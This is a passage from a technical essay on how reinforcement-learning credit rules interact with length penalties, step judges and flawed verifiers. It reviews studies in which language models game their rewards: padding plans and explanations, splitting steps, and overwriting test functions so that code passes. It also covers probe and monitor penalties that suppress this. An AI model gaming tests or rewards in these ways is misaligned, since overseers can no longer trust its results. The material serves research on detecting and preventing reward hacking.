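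DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and performance fell slightly. 1a3orn takes this as evidence that random drift is not the whole explanation, since removing useless variation should not hurt performance. However, adding any other reward makes the model's updates less focused on accuracy, which could also cause a small drop.

Jozdien suggests a middle position, in which strange tokens start as accidents of credit assignment and then become slightly useful, perhaps by giving the model more steps to compute. If so, deleting them should do a little harm. The deletion test has the same weakness as forcing the loan officer to answer at once, because the model has to continue from text it would not normally produce. A better test would sample many continuations from the point where a strange passage begins and compare the rewards of those that enter the passage with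 those that don't. The difference would estimate the quantity that exact credit depends on.

Exact credit stops reinforcing strange text if it is a leftover that the model doesn't use. If the text helps the model, exact credit reinforces it with less noise than uniform credit does. More precise credit would therefore produce less gibberish, but it could also help a private vocabulary develop faster, so legibility might improve or decline.

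### Stopping reinforcement does not remove a habit

According to the sparing argument, finer credit will leave fewer detours and garbled fragments. This is plausible for habits that have not yet formed. For an established habit, a credit of exactly zero does not itself change the habit's probability. Updates to other tokens may change it through shared parameters, but not in any particular direction. Many training setups, including the one in the loan experiment, also penalize the model for departing from its original probabilities, which helps preserve its initial reasoning style.

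Unused reasoning sometimes disappears anyway. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the model's entire reasoning on a number-placement puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt, even though the reward did not penalize length. GRPO's averaging over response length may have favored short correct responses, or longer reasoning may have caused mistakes. In the second case, exact credit for beginning the reasoning would have been negative.

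Reliably removing unused reasoning requires a penalty. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount of reward for each token. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, a 20-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.1. The table shows how including four such sentences would change the expected reward, using invented effects on the chance of a right answer.

| Sentence of 20 tokens | Effect without a penalty | Effect with a penalty |
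|---|---|---|
| Repeated filler | 0 | −0.10 |
| Explanation that helps only the reader | 0 | −0.10 |
| Check that occasionally catches an error | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Decisive step | +0.30 | +0.20 |

If the model includes a sentence with probability $q$, the expected update to that choice is $q(1-q)$ times the figure in the table, under both exact and uniform credit. For filler that appears half the time, this is −0.025. For filler that appears 99% of the time, it is −0.001, because the model rarely leaves it out. A habit this strong therefore disappears slowly, even with a penalty. The penalty makes these updates negative, while exact credit would only reduce their noise.

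The table also shows that a length penalty puts legibility at risk, because it penalizes an explanation that helps only the reader as much as it penalizes filler. The occasional check is also no longer worth its length. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that reasoning will become harder to monitor. Biddulph warns that they could encourage a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. In the loan task, a length penalty might eventually remove the reasoning altogether. Biddulph suggests in a comment on the essay that this would be a loss, because even vestigial reasoning can reveal what a model used to consider.

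### What length penalties have done in practice

A crude length penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a penalty of 0.005 per token to a 1-billion-parameter model. On grade-school mathematics, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 in 50 steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the reward, accuracy minus the length penalty, rose from 0.147 to 0.209 because the penalty fell by more than accuracy did. Finer token-level credit could not have prevented this, since training would still have optimized the same reward.

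More selective penalties avoid much of the loss. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalize long responses only when the model has already mastered the problem and produced a shorter solution to it. Responses became 20–40% shorter, with similar or better accuracy. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a model that had repeatedly second-guessed itself when asked for 1+1 learned to answer directly. Under the sparing argument, finer credit should reduce this kind of detour, but here a change in the reward removed it.

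Shorter reasoning can also be more open. Feron and a coauthor (2026), in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with the reward

$$R=a\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $z$ is the response's length relative to other right responses to the same problem, $\sigma$ is a function that turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha=0.4$, a right response gets a reward of at least 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0, whatever their lengths.

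They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. Among responses that switched to the hinted option, the share that openly relied on the hint rose as the penalty shortened the models' reasoning. Shorter responses were already more open, but this explained only about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty, and Feron and the coauthor do not know what caused the rest. An earlier paper had found that length penalties made models less open about hints, but it measured this by counting keywords such as "professor". Feron and the coauthor instead used a model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, so they did not count responses that mentioned the hint and then dismissed it.

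The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong responses it had checked whole paragraphs at once. It went back to checking every word when instructed to work step by step. The penalized model could still do the careful work, but it had become less likely to do so on a task unlike the mathematics it was trained on.

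These experiments changed the reward and kept credit at the level of whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about token-level credit. A direct test would train two models with the same length penalty, one with uniform credit and one with finer credit, then compare how much filler, explanation and checking remained once the models were equally accurate.

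## One flawed step judge under different credit rules

Many developers have a second model score each reasoning step, rather than scoring only the final answer. If the concentration argument is right, this should cause trouble, because a step judge makes mistakes and finer credit can act on each of them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results so far. Step judges are often better than judges of whole solutions at picking the best of several attempts. In reinforcement learning, however, models can hack step judges severely, and rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better.

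The fault could lie in the judge or in the rule that turns its scores into credit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept the same judge and changed the rule. They trained the judge on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step. The previous best was 56.5. They then used the judge's scores to train Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems.

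### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Let $r_i$ be the judge's score for step $i$ of a response with $n$ steps, and let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. The usual rule adds up the scores from a step onward. The alternative gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to the steps after it:

$$G^{\text{sum}}_t=\sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\qquad G^{\text{min}}_t=\begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

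Training then subtracts a baseline. The following example leaves out that step and uses invented scores. Suppose a model restates a problem, outlines a method, makes a calculation mistake and gives a wrong answer.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Outline a method | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, wrongly | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
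| Give the answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The judge scores the mistake correctly, but summing the step scores still gives the opening steps of a failed solution positive credit. If the model adds another outline scored 0.9, the response's total rises from 1.1 to 2.0, while the minimum stays at −0.5.

The difference between summing step scores and taking their minimum grows with the number of steps. A correct four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 has a sum of 3.4 and a minimum of 0.8. Ten steps of planning with no calculation, each scoring 0.9, have a sum of 9.0 and a minimum of 0.9. Both rules rank the empty plan higher because the judge gives every planning step 0.9 and two of the correct steps only 0.8. Under the minimum, the plan's lead stays at 0.1 however many such steps it adds, while under the sum each added step increases the lead by 0.9.

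Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing gave the planning steps credits of 0.82 to 2.54 and the solution steps −0.17 to −1.24. A softened version of the minimum gave all nine steps small negative credits, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

### What the models learned under each rule

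With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The model had learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it once listed seven steps with headings such as combining constants and applying identities, but never worked out a value. Zhang calls such steps "safe" because they raise the total without making the answer more likely to be right.

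| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | |
| Judge only, summed | about 30 at update 80 | Collapsed at update 25 |
| Judge only, minimum | 49.3 | Hacked the judge from update 270 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | Stable |
| Judge with minimum, plus answers to a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | Stable |

Training with the minimum also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy as training on correct answers. But all the scores except the "about 30" score come from the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3 does not reflect what happened later in that run.

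Around update 270, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge scores each step without access to later steps, so it gives a harmless remark a high score even when the remark is the entire response. Using the minimum step score makes this worse because, unlike the sum, which had rewarded extra steps, the minimum can only stay the same or fall when a step is added. The safest response is therefore a single step with a high score.

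Every run that relied on the judge alone eventually reached this point. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this with the minimum, but not the early collapse with the sum. Even with the minimum, though, these answers did not always prevent collapse. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the judge's scores, some long, repetitive responses with right answers started to earn the full answer reward, and training collapsed within five updates.

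### How much of the difference comes from credit

The comparison is the most direct test of the concentration argument so far because it holds the judge fixed, but it changes the objective as well as the credit. One rule trains the model to maximize the total of the scores, and the other to maximize the lowest score. If the objective is the total, uniform credit also favors the ten-step plan, because its average update is the same as that of exact credit. Precise credit would therefore have made the push toward empty planning less noisy, but would not have caused the collapse on its own.

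The focus on the worst step may also matter less than it seems. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a weighted average of the scores that gives low scores more weight, with a temperature $T$ that controls how much more:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the worst score counts. At the usual setting of $T=0.1$, the wrong calculation in the example has about a million times the weight of the outline. At $T=1$ it has only four times the weight, so the result is closer to a plain average. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with some correct answers included, the model averaged 45.6 at $T=0.1$ and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1, compared with 38.6 before training. The improvement at $T=1$ suggests that training stayed stable mainly because a weighted average cannot grow with the number of steps, although the collapse under the sum occurred on a different base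 model.

The minimum rule can also give more credit to a step that lowers the minimum score, which is the opposite of its objective. Suppose a response's first step scores 0.5. If the second step scores 0.6, the first is the worst and the second gets no credit. If the second scores 0.4, it is the worst and gets 0.4, so the weaker step gets more credit. When the scores are negative, the rule correctly favors the better step, so it is better at discouraging clear mistakes than at choosing between good steps.

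A less prominent result in *Stop Summation* is cleaner evidence about credit. Cheng and colleagues tried two baselines with the same judge and the same minimum rule. One baseline subtracted the other responses' average score per step once for each remaining step, including the current one. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses, one with a single step and one with four, each have a lowest score of 0.6. The single step gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the first of the four steps gets 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.2.

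With this baseline, the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step by avoiding the blank lines that separate steps. One such response gave the median of a triangle as √545, or about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. A baseline that did not depend on the number of steps avoided the problem. This is direct evidence that a credit rule can create an exploit by itself, since the judge, its scores and the minimum were unchanged. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one affected the average update, because its size depended on choices the model had yet to make.

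### Finer credit from the same verdict

The judge in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) is a language model that explains each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It doesn't see the right answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four ways of using the judge's output and tested the resulting models on three sets of competition problems.

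| Rule | What it changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone, with uniform credit | | 41.1 |
| Verdict, with credit only where the step marks agree | Credit | 44.0 |
| 80% verdict and 20% marks for this and later steps | Reward and credit | 41.2 |
| 60% verdict and 40% share of correct steps, with uniform credit | Reward | Lowest of the four |

The highest score came from changing only how credit was assigned, using a selective rule. The rule credits only the steps marked correct when the verdict is good, and blames only the steps marked incorrect when the verdict is bad. This finer credit improved accuracy by about three points even though the judge was fallible, which counts against a simple form of the concentration argument.

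But the selective rule was also exploitable. When Rahman and colleagues trained without additional penalties on steps, the model broke simple operations into many tiny ones. The judge assessed these long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps incorrect, so failed responses received little blame.

With the earlier pass rate of 0.46, this can happen even if the extra steps have no effect on the verdict. If the judge always marks a trivial step correct, that step gets +0.54 when the verdict is good and zero when it is bad, which averages to about +0.25. A harder step that the judge marks correct in every successful response but incorrect in half the failed ones averages about +0.12. Training therefore favors writing the trivial step, though its exact credit is zero, because the selective rule removes the negative credit that would have canceled the positive credit. Training only on successful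 responses has a similar effect.

The two rules that changed the reward also went wrong, in opposite ways. One rewarded the share of correct steps, which is 75% for a solution with three correct steps and one mistake. Splitting the correct steps into nine raises the share to 90% without fixing the mistake, and the model learned to split steps this way. The other rule used marks for later steps, and when Rahman and colleagues trained with it without penalties, the model squeezed each solution into a single step. That rule divides each mark by the number of steps and subtracts an average for every remaining step. When the average is positive, this penalizes longer solutions in the same way as the faulty baseline in *Stop Summation*.

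### When good steps prevent the task from being finished

A judge can also cause trouble by rewarding steps that are useful in moderation. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model could view frames, check audio and run commands over dozens of turns before submitting its work. Besides a reward for the finished edit, a judge scored each turn. The credit for response $i$ at turn $t$ was

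$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

The process term compares the turn's score with scores at the same point in other attempts at the task. The weight $\lambda$ either stayed at 0.5 throughout training, or stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and then fell to zero by update 30.

| | Outcome only | Judge throughout | Judge early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0.284 before training) | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
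| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the judge in place throughout, the model looked at more frames, reasoned longer and made more corrections. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or time before committing to an edit. Each inspection may have deserved its score, but the judge favored inspection regardless of how many the model had already made.

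The judge was still useful early on. On the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions, the model scored 0.201 with outcome rewards alone, 0.239 with the judge throughout and 0.293 with the judge only early on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because long attempts mix good and bad turns more, so one score for the whole attempt is a poor guide to individual turns. But the judge's process scores added new information about quality as well as finer credit. Because the experiment changed both reward and credit, it cannot show which one helped or which did the harm.

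### A task where the true process reward is known

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer the judge's errors from final answers or other judges. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly. The model sees an access-control policy, an AI agent's request to use a tool, and the resulting decision to allow or block the request. It must then explain why the policy led to that decision.

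Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data contains passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can try them all. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would break that guarantee. For example, if a policy blocks every unauthenticated user who sends passwords, those two facts together are a minimal sufficient reason for the block.

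The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall $R$, how much of the best-matching reason the explanation covers:

$$r^{*}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}-\text{penalties for excess length or a wrong decision}$$

Suppose an explanation cites eight features, but only three matter, and those three form a complete reason. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so it earns about 0.55, while an explanation that cites only those three earns 1.

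Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 rounds with each version. They used the true reward only to measure the results. Where the table shows two figures without explanation, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True reward afterward (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
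| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821; 0.678 and 0.648; 0.641 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

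The sufficiency verifier fixes the cited features, varies the rest and measures how often the decision stays the same. An explanation that cites every feature therefore gets the maximum score. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871. Under the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier also led to explanations that cited unnecessary features.

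With the outcome-only verifier, training mostly stopped. Almost every response stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 rounds all eight responses in a group earned the same reward and their credits were zero. Finer credit could not have helped in those rounds, because there was no difference in reward to divide among the tokens.

This study varies the reward but keeps credit uniform within a response, so it is direct evidence about faulty verifiers but only indirect evidence about token-level credit. It supports the earlier calculation, in which uniform credit did not protect against an exploit.

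Exact credit would probably have reinforced the padding too. Suppose the model cannot tell whether a feature matters to a particular decision. In three of ten such cases, citing the feature raises the sufficiency score by 0.2, and in the other seven it makes no difference. Both credit rules favor citing it because doing so raises the score by 0.06 on average. The true reward would also penalize the seven irrelevant citations, so a verifier that counts precision can discourage padding.

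The padding also persisted outside the training tasks. On five unseen real access policies, the padded explanations covered an average of 96.5% of the relevant reason, versus 80.0% for the untrained model. Their precision was among the lowest of the models tested, but their combined score was the highest because citing many features lowers the score less on these policies. This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than most studies of process rewards provide, though the model was still explaining access decisions.

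### Which errors training exploits

The size of a verifier's error poorly predicted how much it harmed training. The outdated policy gave the wrong decision for up to 10% of requests, depending on which rule was missing, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. The sufficiency verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher in about 21% of test comparisons.

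The direction of the error also mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The noisy verifiers were pessimistic, and at high noise levels they reduced true reward about as much as the sufficiency verifier did. But random errors give the model no particular bad habit to learn, so they made its explanations worse without producing the padding.

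When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and models, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. The damage was much smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. Another result suggests that the model must be capable enough to use the exploit. With the sufficiency verifier, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 when it started from a weak initial version, but 0.087 after more preliminary training had made it better at the task.

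Web agents provide a simpler example of a reward error that a model easily learns to exploit. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to choose the next action on a workplace website. Its main reward was nearly all or nothing, with small amounts for the right format or type of action. The paper also tested partial reward for text that resembled the correct action. The average reward quickly reached about 0.6, but the model had learned to repeat the most common click in its prompts, with almost no reasoning. When partial reward applied only to the details of an action, such as which button to click, the model kept writing actions after the marker that should have ended its response. These experiments also changed the reward rather than how training divided it among tokens, so they are indirect evidence about credit.

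### When concentration does harm

Overrating a kind of step does the most harm when the model can easily produce such steps and the credit rule lets the error accumulate. Under summed credit, this happens with planning steps, which are easy to write and overrated by the judge, and each one adds to the total. A bounded rule such as the minimum can delay exploitation without making the judge safe. With the minimum, the model still exploited the same judge, but took about 270 updates to do so instead of 25.

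Precise credit doesn't have to accumulate as a response gets longer. As in the shirt example, exact credits add up to the response's reward minus the expected reward. If the reward is a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole response, that total cannot exceed 1, however many steps the response contains. If the reward is a sum of step scores, exact credit will reinforce padding, and so will uniform credit on average.

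The credit rules that caused problems while the reward stayed the same were inexact. The faulty baseline penalized a response for having more steps, and the selective rule removed blame wherever the judge flagged no mistake. An experiment to isolate the effect of precision would keep one bounded reward with a known upward error and compare uniform credit with exact credit estimated by resampling, as in *VinePPO*.

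## Directing a penalty at the exploiting step

If training can concentrate credit on an exploit, it can also concentrate a penalty there once the developer can recognize the exploit. In the earlier coding example, the model returned stored answers in 10% of attempts, and these always passed, while honest attempts passed 40% of the time. Suppose a detector catches every exploit and subtracts 1 from its reward. The exploit then earns 0, an honest attempt still earns 0.4 on average, and the exploit's expected update changes from 0.054 to 0.1 × 0.9 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.036.

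Penalizing only the exploiting token has the same average effect on that token's update as penalizing the whole response. Subtracting 1 from either the token's credit or the response's reward lowers the token's expected update by 0.09. The response-wide penalty also penalizes the filler around the exploit, but this effect cancels on average, just as undeserved credit does. Aiming the penalty can therefore help only by reducing noise or by changing the updates to the steps that lead up to the exploit.

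### Giving each reward its own tokens

The most developed method for directing credit this way is MRTPO, which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. It applies when several verifiers score the same response. In their text-to-SQL task, a model turns a question into a database query, and three verifiers check the format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result. The usual approach normalizes each reward within the group of responses, adds up the results and gives every token the sum, so a wrong column name gets credit for the response's good formatting.

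MRTPO places each reward's credit separately:

1. For each verifier, write out what it checks as text, such as the required format, the database's error message or the correct query.
2. Run the finished response through the model twice, once with all these texts in the prompt and once with one verifier's text removed.
3. At each position, measure how far the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence used earlier, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
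4. Turn the distance $q_{k,t}$ for reward $k$ at position $t$ into a weight, where $\bar q_k$ is the average distance over the response:

$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.5$, a token with no relevance to a reward still gets half the uniform amount of credit, and a token four times as relevant as average gets 2.5 times the uniform amount. In one example, a query reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone". Removing the error message changes the model's predictions mostly at that name, so the name gets much more of the blame than the rest of the query.

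In text-to-SQL, 26% to 29% of the tokens accounted for 80% of a reward's total distance. Credit is less concentrated, because half of it is spread evenly across all tokens. The formula gives each of those high-distance tokens about twice the uniform credit and each of the others about 0.64 times the uniform credit, so roughly a quarter of the response gets a little over half of the credit.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.55% on six text-to-SQL tests with uniform credit and 73.15% with MRTPO. It averaged 72.56% when Zhai and colleagues used one profile of weights for all three rewards, so separate profiles account for about 0.6 of the 1.6 points gained. Shuffling the weights within each response gave 71.03%, so the gain depends on where the credit goes. Because the rewards were the same throughout, these results are direct evidence about credit, but only about its effect on skill.

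MRTPO also avoids most of the bias that affects some other weighting rules. The distance at a position depends on the preceding text, not on the token the model draws there, so the weighting does little to reinforce useless phrases. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the weight depended on the drawn token. Some bias remains in MRTPO because it divides by an average over the whole response and because the error message comes from the response's own query.

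Zhai and colleagues did not test any exploits, and they warn that more efficient optimization also makes it easier to optimize a misspecified reward. But a developer could add a tampering verifier, with a text that forbids rewriting the tests. Suppose a 20-token response passes the tests by tampering, so it gets a credit of +1 from the tests and −1 from the tampering verifier. The two cancel on every token if credit is uniform or if both verifiers share one profile. Now suppose the verifiers have separate profiles, and the exploiting token is twice as relevant as average to the tests and five times as relevant as average to the tampering verifier. Its weights are then 1.5 and 3, and its credit is −1.5. The other 19 tokens, including any reasoning that led to the tampering, get about +0.08 each.

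### Test rewriting that fails, recedes and returns

An exploit can look harmless early in training and become profitable later. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could overwrite the test function, though no prompt suggested it. In all five runs of each model, training went through three phases:

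- **Failure (steps 0 to 10).** Many responses rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, which the model's own solution then failed.
- **Retreat (steps 10 to 25).** The models went back to honest attempts, which rarely passed.
- **Return (from about step 25).** They rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant strategy.

Defining a new test function, the first step in the exploit, went from earning almost no reward to earning a high reward because the models had learned to complete the exploit. The exact credit for that step would have risen too.

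Solving problems honestly delayed the models' return to rewriting tests. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to it, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models returned to the exploit sooner. This fits the earlier formula, in which the exploit's expected update shrinks as the honest pass rate rises.

Wu and Tang then tried to suppress the exploit using the models' internal states. They wrote 80 pairs of matched sentences on subjects other than coding, where one sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between a model's internal states on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction, and a response scores highly if its own internal state points that way. (The paper describes taking this state from the end of the prompt, but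 then every response to a prompt would score the same, so the state presumably comes from the response.) If a response's score is $z$ standard deviations above its group's average, its reward $r$ becomes

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\qquad (z>0)$$

where $\sigma(z)$ rises from 0.5 toward 1 as $z$ grows. Responses at or below the average keep their reward. The new reward sets the credit for the whole response, so the method makes no attempt to find the exploiting tokens.

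The table shows results in percent, with $\alpha=2$. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model could overwrite the test function, and problems solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
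| Fixed deduction for a high shortcut score | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Shortcut discount, as in the formula | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Tests closed to overwriting | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The discount worked best, but at this strength it is a penalty. It cuts the reward for a successful exploit one standard deviation above average from 3.5 to −1.6. With $\alpha=1$, the reward would be 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time in that setting.

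### How large a penalty must be

The same comparison explains results from several other experiments. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, Qwen3-4B could also overwrite the function that tested its code. A correct format earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned 3 more. One intervention subtracted 3 from any response flagged by a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. An exploit then earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and the exploit took over in one of three runs. A penalty of 4 would have reduced its average to −0.1.

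If passing adds $b$ to the reward and the detector catches a fraction $d$ of exploits, the penalty must exceed $b/d$ for an exploit to earn less on average than an honest failure. With $b=3$ and $d=0.9$, that is about 3.3. A smaller penalty may still be enough if the model often succeeds honestly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) put the average reward for an honest attempt at about 1.25, assuming a 35% success rate and some false alarms. This is more than the exploit's 0.8, but the exploit would still earn more on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time, or partway through a response once an honest solution has clearly failed. Neither uniform nor exact credit can correct this, because cheating still earns more when the model is stuck, even after the penalty.

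*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a penalty depends strongly on its size. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal states and subtracted its score, between 0 and 1, times a strength $\lambda$ from a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. Without a penalty, and with a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to pass by any means necessary, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions cheated. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1% and 5%. At $\lambda=1$, where even an exploit detected with full confidence earns no less than an honest failure, it was 30% after 120 steps, and at $\lambda=0.5$ it was 81%. With further training at $\lambda=1$, cheating fell to zero.

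Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) found that smaller penalties can work when honest success is common. Their models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and could edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the model cheated more than 96% of the time. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a successful exploit still got a positive reward, compared with 0 for an honest failure and 1 for an honest success. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising.

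### What the developer must know in advance

The interventions differ in how much the developer must know about the exploit. The figures in the table come from different tasks and use different definitions, so they show how well each method did in its own setting but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Intervention | What the developer needs | Hacking | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with exact labels, *Steering RL Training* | Hidden tests for every response | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
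| Screening with exact labels, *Steering RL Training* | Hidden tests for every response | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Penalty for tampering, Khalifa and colleagues | A list of what must not change | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Clean starting data, Khalifa and colleagues | Correct answers for the starting data | Near 0% | 78% of puzzles solved |
| Shortcut discount, Wu and Tang | Sentence pairs about shortcuts | 15–25% | Below training without the loophole |
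| Penalty from internal states, Jiang and colleagues | Many labeled shortcuts on similar tasks | 1–5% of passes | Honest passes rose from 5–8% to 27–32% of attempts |

The shortcut discount seems to need the least, since its sentence pairs contain no code. But Wu and Tang also tried directions for deception and evaluation awareness, and chose the shortcut direction because it tracked the hacking they had already observed. Cleaning the starting data requires no detector during reinforcement learning, but it removes only the exploits the model would have learned from that data. Two of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues trained without any such data still discovered an exploit.

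Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the model not to tamper. A strict instruction stopped the cheating, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. This approach differs from using prompts that permit hacking during training.

Screening removes flagged responses from the update, so a caught exploit is neither rewarded nor penalized. Any exploit the monitor misses still pushes the model toward cheating. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. In one screening run, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, so the few exploits it missed came to dominate the updates. Even with exact labels, screening let a related habit grow, because it kept responses that overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. At equal monitor accuracy, though, screening left the model about 2.3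 points better at coding than penalties did.

Knowing the exploit in advance makes a large difference when the labels are imperfect. The 2025 benchmark trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, on examples of the same kind of test tampering. A penalty based on this probe held hacking at 0% in all three runs. Wong and colleagues' larger study used ten runs per condition and twice as many steps. With a probe trained on data from other tasks, the model still hacked in most runs. A probe trained on the exploit itself, with examples from earlier unmonitored runs, suppressed hacking again.

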